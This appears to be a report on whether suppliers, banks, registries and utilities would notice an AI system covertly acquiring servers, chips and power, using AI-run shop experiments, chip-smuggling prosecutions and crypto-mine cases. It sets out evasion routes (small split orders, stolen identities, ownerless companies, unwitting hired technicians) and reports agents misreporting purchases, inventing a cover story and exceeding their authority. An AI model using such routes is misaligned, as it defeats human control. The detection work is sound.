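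In December Anthropic reported on a second phase, again under the title *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius ran on newer models and had software that tracked suppliers and showed what each item had cost. It expanded to New York and London, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic still withheld a payment interface, so that Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything.

Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius as chief executive. Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents agreed to a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for delivery in January, and they dropped it only when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so Cash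 was a poor check on Claudius.

Claudius exceeded its authority at least once. After a report of shoplifting, it began negotiating to hire an employee as its security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed off after another employee told it that it had no power to hire anyone.

### The shop and the café

Andon Labs gave its later agents much more freedom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays reports by Business Insider and SFGate, the founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, a corporate credit card and $100,000. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Luna chose the products and suppliers, and *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, mentions consignment deals and relationships with local artists. *Anthropic’s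 office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna also picked two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs is their legal employer.

The café opened in Stockholm in the same month with a budget of a little over $21,000. The company secured the lease here too. Its agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and arranged the internet connection and electricity. The electricity contract lasts three years, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment*.

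That contract is the closest any of these agents came to obtaining physical infrastructure. Mona arranged it for the café, with the owner's permission. Nobody has reported that the electricity company found anything strange, and it would have had little reason to, since every café needs power.

Identity checks seem to have mattered more with the Swedish authorities. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Andon Labs says that Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, the electronic ID that Swedish banks issue to customers. Mona attached a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision.

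Neither business has made money. By May the café had taken about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though much of the spending went on one-off set-up costs. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that most days in November still brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. An agent that can't cover the cost of running its own model can't fund a second copy from its earnings, so these results support the view that earning money honestly is still an obstacle. However, they come from a gift shop and a café, and an agent selling software or text might do better.

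It is unclear how independently the agents work. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told a Fortune editor that the agents run businesses without a single human decision-maker. SFGate's reporter thought that Luna still needed people to rubber-stamp its decisions, and one of the shop's clerks said he felt almost as if he were running the store himself. A supplier could not tell from an order whether somebody at Andon Labs had approved it.

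### Which orders were odd, and who noticed

| Purchase or commitment | What was odd about it | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cubes, office shop | Claudius charged less than it had paid | The loss showed in the shop's accounts |
| Payments to a Venmo account | The account did not exist | Anthropic does not say |
| Onion contract for $260 | US law bans such contracts | An Anthropic employee, before it went ahead |
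| 120 eggs, café | The café has no stove | Café staff, in the first week |
| 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes, café | Mona wanted them for fresh sandwiches | Baristas |
| 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves, café | Far more than a tiny café needs | Baristas |
| Supplies for a Fortune conference | The agent recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before | Fortune, whose staff were testing the agent |

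The café's baristas put the strangest deliveries on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions that Luna also placed large unnecessary orders, and the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) indicates that one was for candles.

Most of these mistakes have a mundane explanation. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that Mona forgets what it has ordered once the order drops out of its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. An agent with this problem can easily buy the same thing twice. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also forgot a policy it had written, and had to be reminded of it before dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Fortune's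 agent made the opposite mistake when about 25 journalists sent it dozens of requests at the same time, and it recorded some items as bought when they were not.

People who knew what the business needed quickly noticed odd orders when the goods arrived. A barista needs no training to see that a café without a stove can't use 120 eggs. The wholesaler didn't know what the café needed. Sellers seldom know this about their buyers, and an order is odd only in relation to the buyer's needs. At ten customers a day and two napkins each, 6,000 napkins would last the café 300 days, but a restaurant that serves 300 people a day would use them in ten.

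Renting a cloud server doesn't involve a delivery. If Mona had rented an unnecessary server instead of buying napkins, the baristas would have seen nothing arrive, and the first person with a chance to notice would have been whoever read the card statement.

Another possible indicator is a business committing to spend more money than it has, though this too can have an innocent explanation. The San Francisco shop's three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, which is 2.7 times Luna's budget. A bank looking for new businesses that take on far more than they can afford might well flag it. But Luna's founders signed the lease, rather than Luna itself, and they knew the shop was an experiment that might never pay for itself.

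### The $6,531 cloud bill

The agent that started five oversized Amazon servers in May 2026 to scan a hobby network bought far more than the job required, as Mona did with the napkins. The bill was $6,531 for 24 hours, or about $272 an hour.

Budget alerts offer limited protection. Amazon updates the billing figures behind its alerts up to three times a day, so a warning can come eight hours or more after the spending began. At $272 an hour, eight hours cost almost $2,200. The servers keep running after the alert unless the customer has set up an automatic response.

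A careful acquisition would be much harder to spot than this accident. Two rented H100 accelerators, enough to run a capable open-weight model, cost about $131 a day at Akash's price, and the accident cost 50 times that. A daily spending alert set at $500 would catch the accident but not the rental of two accelerators. A monthly limit of $500 would stop the accident in under two hours and the rental in under four days, but it would also stop any legitimate project that needed a server of that size. The customer would have to raise the limit for such a project, and an agent could then hide its own server within the allowance.

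### Telling a mistake from a deliberate acquisition

An invoice records the buyer, the goods, the quantity, the price and usually an address, but not why the buyer wanted the goods. Five large servers on an Amazon bill could result from a bad estimate, an instruction from the operator or an agent's attempt to set up a place to run unobserved. Investigators have to look at what happens after the purchase, and the AI-run businesses show that the obvious signs are less reliable than they seem.

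A purchase unrelated to the task is weak evidence that an AI is acquiring infrastructure for itself. An AI could do nothing with eggs bought for a café without a stove, or with tungsten cubes bought for an office snack shop. The electricity contract was the one purchase that an AI seeking independence would value, and it was also among the most sensible things Mona arranged. Investigators would therefore do better to ask whether the agent itself could use what it bought, and to give more attention to computing power, access to models, money and login credentials than to odd purchases such as napkins. But almost any digital task gives an agent some reason to want computing power, so what the server is running, and whether it keeps running after the task has ended, are better evidence than the order.

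Persistence after a correction is also ambiguous when an agent has a poor memory, because it may have forgotten the correction. After an employee questioned its discount codes, Claudius announced that it would abolish them, but it was offering them again within days. Luna has repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked staff to remove it. Neither case suggests a secret plan. A forgetful agent will probably repeat a cancelled order openly, through the same account and supplier. It would be more worrying if a cancelled server reappeared at a different provider, under another name, or as several orders small enough not to need a manager's approval. Those changes would suggest that the agent remembers the refusal and is working around it.

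Mona, by contrast, tried to correct its mistakes. Willison quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. An agent that tries to undo a purchase is unlikely to have made it for itself. Willison objects to the experiment because the suppliers and the police never agreed to spend time on it, and he wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. Such approval would also help with detection if the person knows what the business needs and does not approve everything automatically.

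Concealment is the strongest of the three signs, but a false record alone does not establish it. Fortune's agent wrote that it had bought things it had not, which would look like fraud in a company's books, but it gained nothing by doing so. On 1 April 2025, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then gave Anthropic's staff an explanation closer to a cover story, citing a meeting with the company's security team that had never taken place. Anthropic does not fully understand the episode, but Claudius had also tried to send many emails to the real security team, which makes it less likely that it was trying to avoid attention.

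An investigator could check whether the false statements follow a pattern. Random errors should sometimes make the agent look better and sometimes worse, and should appear in its private notes as well as its reports. If the notes correctly list a server that its report to the manager omits, the agent had the information and withheld it. This comparison requires records the agent cannot edit, such as the bank's statement and the supplier's copy of the order.

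Deceiving a supplier is different from deceiving the operator. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude models lied to suppliers, made up competing quotes and fixed prices with rival agents more often than other leading models did. This was bad conduct, but the models' instructions told them to pursue profit, so it is little evidence that they wanted anything for themselves. Still, an agent willing to lie to suppliers for its employer's profit could use the same deception to acquire infrastructure.

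### How payment schemes label an agent's purchase

Payment companies have begun building systems that record when an AI agent makes a purchase. They want merchants to accept honest agents and to know who is liable when something goes wrong. These records could also help an investigator, because the agent does not control them.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which it launched in September 2025, relies on "mandates", digital documents that carry a cryptographic signature. Anyone can check the signature, and changing the document afterwards makes it invalid. A purchase without the customer present works roughly as follows:

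1. The customer signs an intent mandate, which describes what the agent may buy, at what price and until when.
2. The agent finds an offer that fits, and a cart mandate fixes the exact items and the total.
3. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

Visa and Mastercard announced their schemes in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number for one agent acting for one cardholder. The card's issuer can then recognise the agent's purchases, and the cardholder can set limits on them. Visa later added a protocol that has approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell them from unknown bots.

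Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, took a different approach with x402, also from 2025. When an agent requests a paid service, the seller's server replies with a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a transfer, usually in stablecoins, and repeats the request. The agent doesn't need an account, and the wallet may belong to someone who has never passed an identity check.

| Way of paying | Does the seller or bank learn that an agent paid? | For whom? | Within what limit? |
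|---|---|---|---|
| Google's mandates | Yes | The customer who signed | The limit in the signed mandate |
| Visa and Mastercard tokens | Yes | The cardholder | Limits that the cardholder sets for the agent |
| Coinbase's x402 | Not from the payment itself | A wallet address only | Any limit stays in the payer's own wallet software |
| A person's ordinary card | No | The cardholder | The card's general credit limit |

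A signed limit would make some disputes easy to settle. If a manager authorised $200 of café supplies and the agent tried to spend $900, the order would not match the mandate, and the seller or the bank could refuse the payment. The limit would not have stopped most of the orders in the Hall of Shame, because a mandate cannot show that an agent used its authority badly while staying within it. Napkins are café supplies, for example, and 6,000 of them may well cost less than $200.

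### What the merchant, the card issuer and the landlord see

Luna has a corporate credit card. Unless Andon Labs uses one of the agent schemes, a merchant that takes Luna's order sees a company name, a card number and a delivery address. The card issuer sees the merchant, the amount and the time, but usually not the items. It might notice a burst of orders in one night, like those from Fortune's agent, because thieves also spend quickly with a stolen card. A call to the cardholder would settle whether the card was stolen. The landlord sees even less, because the founders signed the lease and an established company with human owners pays the rent.

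If an agent types in a person's card number, nobody outside the business can separate its purchases from that person's. The cardholder's long history of normal spending makes the agent's orders look safe. The issuer also can't enforce a limit on the agent's spending, since it knows how much credit the cardholder has but not how much of it the agent may use. If the cardholder later disputes a charge, the issuer cannot easily tell whether the agent overspent or the customer regrets the purchase. The remaining evidence is in the agent's own logs, which the agent may be able to change.

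A company can avoid part of this problem by giving its agents only tokens, never card numbers. Any unlabelled purchase by an agent would then break the rules, whatever it bought. An agent trying to hide would still look for a card number in somebody's email or saved passwords. An outsider also couldn't treat an unlabelled payment as suspicious while most payments, human or not, carry no label.

The labels will also become less distinctive. Slashdot reported that in September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents with email, phone, banking, a browser and computing environments. Pion currently has a waiting list. If such platforms spread, a bank that flagged every customer whose buyer is an AI would mostly find shops and cafés.

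The schemes have a more basic weakness for infrastructure. They suit purchases made through a checkout, whereas cloud providers and electricity companies usually open an account and bill it later. The agent that ran up the $6,531 bill started servers in an existing account, and the operator was charged afterwards, just as if a person had started them. The agent made no payment, so no mandate or token would have recorded its purchase. Mona's electricity contract raises the same difficulty, since a monthly power bill doesn't show who arranged the supply. The useful limit in such cases is one on the account itself, such as a cap on the number of servers the agent's login can start, and only the customer and the provider can set it.

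## AI chips bought through shell companies

Nobody has caught an AI system secretly buying AI chips, but people do it regularly. Since October 2022 the US has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have responded by buying through companies that lie about where the chips will go. These cases are the best available evidence on whether sellers, banks and registries notice a hidden buyer of AI hardware. The evidence is biased because only detected schemes reach court, and much of it consists of allegations that have not yet been tested at trial.

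### Hao Global

The best-documented scheme used Hao Global, a Houston shell company owned by Alan Hao Hsu. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty. The Wire China, which reconstructed the purchases from court documents, puts the total at around 7,000 chips.

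Hsu bought them from Lenovo. In October 2024, he placed his first order, for 60 circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, was the buyer behind the next order. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. This time he said the user was an AI company in Thailand. In February, agents from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security detained the first shipment in Atlanta. Neither account explains what led the agents to check it.

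The smugglers then switched to warehouses around New York. Prosecutors say workers there covered Nvidia's labels with the made-up brand name "SANDKYAN" and that the ring exported the chips to Canada as "adapters". In early May, somebody told investigators about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited two days later, and agents quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled. Agents were waiting when they came to collect the chips on 28 May. Two other men charged in the case have pleaded not guilty.

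The scheme ran for about four months before the Atlanta detention and three more after it. The detention closed only one route, as did OpenAI's repair of Artifactory.

### The dummy servers

A much larger case involves Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other men. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the men had a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

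The manufacturer audited Company-1 in August 2025, after the real servers had left. According to the indictment, the defendants filled rented warehouse space with non-working replicas. They later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and a surveillance camera filmed them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. The department does not say whether the replicas fooled the auditors or what first exposed the scheme.

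The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced that prosecutors had added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case on 8 December 2026. He allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and for customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, and Shao is a fugitive.

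Nvidia had at some point put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list, but such a list does little against a buyer who can order under another name. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the "customer's customer's customer". That defence is self-interested, but it fits these cases. Nvidia sells to server makers, which sell to companies like Hao Global, which sell to other buyers.

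### An order that the sellers refused

Sellers stopped one large order. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three men who allegedly tried to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. In October 2023, one, Tommy Shad English, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and certified in writing that the servers were not going to China. He paid more than $20 million in January 2024.

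That month, he asked the seller to copy his two partners on an email thread about the compliance review. The seller noticed that one partner's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. In February, the chip maker tried to verify the Thai user but could not, and the sale fell through. English tried again in April with a different Thai company and an order for 500 servers, but that sale also failed. Prosecutors charged the men in March 2026, about two years later.

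CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's statement that the case showed its checks work well. The checks did work here, but English had helped by exposing his Chinese partner. The more useful lesson is that Nvidia tried to confirm the user's identity itself. Hsu also named a Thai company that was not the real user, and Lenovo still accepted his deposit and agreed to a delivery schedule.

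### How well the official warning signs work

In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a list of warning signs for chip sellers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it pairs suspicious customer behaviour with checks that sellers should make. The bureau and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, also issued a joint notice to banks, which AMLP Forum describes as a list of signs of export-control evasion. The table compares four common signs with what prosecutors and reporters have disclosed about the three cases.

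| Warning sign | Hao Global | Company-1 | The Thai order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New company with no trading history | A shell company, but its age is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Address shared with other firms | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Payment by a third party | Yes, but the money passed through Hao Global first | Not reported | Not reported |
| No data centre able to house the order | Probably, since one real buyer was a logistics firm | Probably, since the servers were supposedly in rented warehouses | The chip maker could not verify the user |

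A company's age is a weak sign. Fortune Global was formed in 2020, two years before the export rules, so a search for recently formed companies would have missed it. A mismatch between a company's business and its purchases can be more informative. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never handled a property deal and allegedly bought chips for China. It exported 400 Nvidia A100s before investigators stopped two further shipments. The name alone could have made a seller suspicious, but the man accused of supplying the chips is also a defendant.

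None of the published accounts mentions a shared address, so the cases cannot show whether that sign works. But The Wire China found a shared contact detail. Fortune Global's website was set up with an email address from Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company that appears to control Fortune Global. The seller could have looked this up before accepting the order if it had known Fortune Global was involved.

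Third-party payment was a useful warning sign, but mostly for banks. Lenovo received its deposit from its customer, Hao Global, and only a bank could see that Hao Global had received the same sum from Hong Kong two days earlier. In another case, a California reseller, EarthMade Computer, received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping companies are normally paid to move servers and have little reason to buy them on that scale.

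The most promising sign is the lack of a data centre, because a data centre is expensive to fake. EarthMade allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, the $510 million worth of servers that left in the spring of 2025 would be about 1,800 machines. If each drew 10 kilowatts, like a server with eight H100s, they would need 18 megawatts before cooling. Dummy servers can carry real serial numbers but use no electricity, so an auditor who asked for the electricity bill, or for a few servers to be switched on, would have learned more than one who checked serial numbers.

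All four signs also produce false alarms. A legitimate new cloud company may have no trading history, an investor who pays its bills and a data centre still under construction. Legitimate data-centre developers also use shell companies to hide their plans from competitors and landowners. A seller who refused every such customer would turn away much of the market.

### Checking a chip's location

Chips could also report their location. After the Janford arrests, the chair of the House of Representatives' China committee called for a law requiring location checks, according to The Edge Singapore. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delays along the way can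 make a chip seem farther away than it is, but they can't make it seem closer, because the reply can't arrive faster than the signal travels.

Such a check would have helped expose the dummy servers, which could not have responded to it. The working chips in China would have responded too slowly to pass as chips in Southeast Asia. A real chip that is still in its box cannot respond either, so the seller would need to set a deadline for bringing new servers online.

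The location check would do little against an AI system that bought chips and used them at the address it gave the seller, because the chips' reply would show where they were but not who controlled them.

### How much smuggling goes unseen

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from resale offers, shipping data and reports of individual deals. The estimate covers only 2024, and the export rules have changed since then. In December 2025 President Trump said the US would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, which made some of the chips in Hsu's orders legal to export with permission.

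Hsu's 7,000 chips would be 5 per cent of Grunewald and Fist's central estimate. The Super Micro case could involve far more. At EarthMade's price and eight chips per server, $510 million would buy about 14,500 chips and $2.5 billion about 71,000, although newer servers cost more, which would lower both figures. A few cases of this size would account for much of the estimate, so the total may depend largely on a few large schemes that investigators may not have found.

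These numbers suggest that thousands of accelerators can change hands under false names for months, though they don't provide a detection rate for AI systems. Speaking to The Wire China, the policy analyst Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the proposal for identity checks on cloud customers, asked how many more schemes like Hsu's there are. He found the case striking because the smugglers worked inside the US, where enforcement is much more active than in Malaysia or Singapore.

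### What happens to a bank's suspicions

A suspicious activity report usually begins when software flags a set pattern, such as money that arrives from abroad and leaves within days. An analyst compares the alert with the customer's file and past transactions, then closes it or opens a case. A US bank must generally report a suspected crime involving $5,000 or more within 30 days of detecting it, or within 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. The report lists the people, accounts and amounts and explains what looked wrong. The bank must not tell the customer about the report.

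Suspicious activity reports go to FinCEN, which received about 4.6 million of them in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day, too many for anyone to read them all closely. Police, prosecutors and regulators search the database for names they are already investigating, and FinCEN's analysts look for patterns across many reports. Holland & Knight (2026) describes an operation, aimed partly at money-service businesses near the Mexican border, that used about 87,000 suspicious activity reports and more than a million reports of cash transactions.

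Banks file more useful reports when FinCEN has told them what to look for, and it publishes advisories that they can build into their monitoring systems. One alert, which Willkie (2026) summarises, describes how Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses front companies. The joint notice on export controls gives banks a key term to include in their reports, so investigators can find all reports on that subject with one search. A bank that suspected an AI of running a customer's account would have no obvious term to use, and investigators might not find its report among millions of others.

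Most alerts lead to no further action. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a Bank Policy Institute survey, covered 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of the reports. The institute represents large US banks, which want lighter reporting duties, so it had an interest in a low figure. The figure may also miss reports that investigators used without contacting the bank. Even so, the survey shows that banks do a lot of work for each useful report.

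Hao Global held the money from Hong Kong for two days. A bank that reported it within the 30-day limit would have been too late to stop the deposit, though possibly early enough to help investigators with the rest of the order. EarthMade stopped receiving payments from the shipping companies in October 2024, and agents arrested its owner two years later. Because bank reports are secret, nobody outside the government knows whether a bank had reported either company, and prosecutors' silence is not evidence that the banks missed anything.

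An AI that bought two servers would give its bank less to notice. Its shell company might receive many small payments from customers and send one large payment to a computer dealer. In a study of human smuggling, FinCEN found that one consistent indicator was a payment between parties whose relationship the bank could not verify. The AI's company might show the same sign if strangers paid it for no clear reason, but so might any online shop with a poor website.

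### Registers of company owners

Investigators can use a beneficial ownership register to find out who owns or controls a company. Congress ordered one in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, and companies began reporting in January 2024. Each company had to give the name, birth date, address and identity document of anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of it or had substantial control. The register was open to the authorities and, under some conditions, to banks, but not to the public.

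In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the US from reporting its owners. This covered nearly all of the about 32 million companies it had expected to report. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners. FinCEN made the change through a rule and left the 2021 act in place, so a later rule could restore the requirement.

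Hao Global and Janford Realtor were American companies, so the exemption would cover both. Even without it, the register might not have helped much. Hsu owned Hao Global, and two of the defendants owned Janford, so truthful entries would have given investigators the right names, but only once something else had made them suspicious. Fortune Global's listed ownership, by contrast, does not show its connection to Shengda. On paper, a person named Wang Lei owns all of it, and The Wire China had to use website records and a supplier's filings to link the two companies.

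Britain's company register is public, and in November 2025 the government began requiring directors and controlling owners to verify their identities. This makes it harder to invent a director, but a real person who lends their name to the company can still pass the check.

### Companies that software controls

A smuggler can at least name a real owner. Some legal scholars think that an AI system would not need one. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern described how a limited liability company, a common and flexible type of American company, might end up under the control of software:

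1. A person forms the company and becomes its only member, which is the legal term for an owner.
2. The person writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the company does whatever the software decides.
3. The person withdraws without passing the membership to anyone else.

If the company still exists after the third step, it can own servers and sign leases because the law treats a company as a legal person, so the software would not need any rights of its own.

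The main legal difficulty with an ownerless LLC is that many states dissolve an LLC after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. Alternatively, two LLCs could own each other, so that each always has a member. Matthew Scherer disagreed, arguing in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that legislators never meant to allow permanently ownerless companies and that courts would be unlikely to interpret the law as allowing them.

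Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled by software would be especially successful at crime, because the threat of prison does not deter software. He also doubted that governments would ban such companies, because US states and foreign countries compete for registration fees. A founder could therefore register wherever there was the least scrutiny.

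Scherer seems to have the stronger argument about what a court would do, but an AI acquiring infrastructure might never face a court. It would need a company that suppliers accept for a few months. Landlords and computer dealers do not usually study a company's operating agreement, and a company can pay its bills even if a judge might later dissolve it.

A state registry would probably not object to an AI system forming a shell company. Most US states ask for the company's name, the name of the person filing the papers, and a registered agent, which is a person or commercial firm that receives the company's legal mail. They generally do not ask who owns the company or check the filer's identity.

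Since 2018, US banks have had to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company that opens an account, along with one person who has significant responsibility for managing it. A company without members could leave the list of owners empty, but it would still need to name a manager. To get a federal tax number, it would also have to name a responsible individual who has a taxpayer number. The AI would therefore need a stolen identity or a person willing to be named. A bank or cloud provider could expose a stolen identity with a phone call, but a company that used only cryptocurrency might not have a bank.

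### How an AI's purchases would differ

Smugglers have to move chips across a border, which exposes them to customs officers, couriers and warehouse workers. Agents caught Hao Global's shipments in Atlanta and New Jersey on their way out of the country. An AI could avoid this exposure by buying chips in the US and running them there. Lenovo described its dealings with Hsu as a "standard U.S. domestic sale", and that description might be accurate for a purchase by an AI's company. Because the chips would stay in the US, the seller would have no false destination to discover or export licence to ask about.

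Smugglers also have a reason to buy thousands of chips, because they earn money on each one they resell. An AI could start with a single server of eight H100s, which would cost about $281,000 at EarthMade's price, less than a five-hundredth of Hsu's total. Renting one would be much cheaper at first.

Human smugglers also discuss their schemes with accomplices, who may report them. According to prosecutors, one of the men behind the Thai order said he should provide more details about his company, and English replied, "I fake these weeks ago". The relabelling in New York was coordinated in a group chat of 20 to 30 people, any of whom could have gone to the authorities. Grunewald believes the New Jersey tip came from a person acting out of conscience. An AI would need fewer accomplices, and it could produce the websites, accounts and company presentations that English did not want to spend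 time on.

But somebody has to receive the server, plug it in and replace a failed power supply. An AI could hire people for this by email without telling them they were working for an AI, much as Mona found suppliers and staff for the Stockholm café. These workers would not know of any crime to report, so a whistleblower reward would not prompt them to come forward. They would also have no reason to lie to an inspector. Gong's alleged warehouse crew might have given a rehearsed story about the chips, but an unwitting technician would probably say that the boss had never phoned or visited.

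## Hidden cryptocurrency mines found by electricity utilities

AI chips need an electricity supply wherever they are installed. The closest precedent for hidden computing that draws a lot of power is illegal cryptocurrency mining. Miners fill houses and shops with specialised machines that run day and night, and many steal the electricity. Utilities have searched for these mines for years, so there is data on how many they found, what gave the mines away and, in a few cases, how long detection took.

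### Malaysia's illegal mines

Malaysia's state-owned utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), lost RM4.57 billion between 2020 and August 2025, largely to illegal miners, and identified 13,827 mining premises, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss* (2025). *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the totals at 14,489 premises and RM5.14 billion by late November, or about RM355,000 per site. Arrests are much rarer, with 629 from 2022 to July 2026, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026).

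TNB and the police use drones to look for unexpected heat over rows of shops and abandoned houses, and officers on the ground carry sensors that detect irregular power use, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Star as *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). Residents have also phoned to report strange birdsong, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the noise of their machines. TNB has 5.56 million smart meters, is testing meters on the transformers that supply whole neighbourhoods, and keeps a database of owners and tenants it suspects.

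Officials give smart meters much of the credit. Bernama's *DTM And Smart Meters Help Uncover More Electricity Theft* (2026) reports that theft cases among customers with smart meters rose from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, which the energy minister attributed to better technology. More meters and more theft would also raise the number. The five-year total was 5,133 theft cases of every kind. Even if all of them were mines, they would be only about a third of the mines found, so most mines must have been found in some other way. The smart-meter cases were also small, with an average loss of about RM8,000.

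Operators have responded by moving often, fitting heat shields, guarding their doors with cameras and broken glass, and renting through other people. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) describes a group that ran 71 machines in three cities in the southern state of Johor. The group used houses and a shop rented through a third party, and tapped power before it reached the meter. Police arrested three men after about a month of operation, but have not said what led them there. Judging by Iranian figures that Parshall collects, mining machines draw about 3.3 kilowatts each, so each of the four premises probably used about 60 kilowatts, as much as 50 average American homes.

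A month is fast compared with the case of a mostly empty mall on the Strait of Malacca, which took in miners in early 2022. They had left by early 2025, but only after a TikTok video of the operation went viral. Bloomberg does not say whether they were stealing power.

The landlord is often the first person outside the operation to learn of a mine, because the landlord gets the bill. Some owners never transfer the electricity account to their tenant, and the minister told parliament that this leaves them liable for hundreds of thousands of ringgit. Owners of rented houses still faced claims in October 2026, judging by the headline of Yahya (2026), *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB*. One landlord faced a bill of RM1.1 million, according to *Government should ensure TNB acts within hours to combat electricity theft*, a statement from the DAP, a Malaysian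 political party. The party argues that a utility with smart meters should notice unusual use within hours. In an investigation of a hidden AI system, the name on the electricity account may likewise belong to someone who has never seen the machines.

### Russian miners who paid at the wrong rate

Many illegal miners in Russia pay for their electricity but sign up as households, which are charged less than businesses, and then run industrial equipment. www1.ru (2025) describes household connections with loads of up to 200 kilowatts. The electricity retailer in Irkutsk, a Siberian region with a lot of mining, estimated in August 2025 that there were more than 8,000 suspected sites.

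Because these miners have working meters, the retailer looks for a sharp rise in use or a change in its daily pattern. A deputy energy minister said that inspectors visit a flat if it uses more than 30 to 40 per cent of its building's electricity. The retailer can then sue for the difference between the two rates. By August 2023 it had filed 1,491 such lawsuits and won 855.

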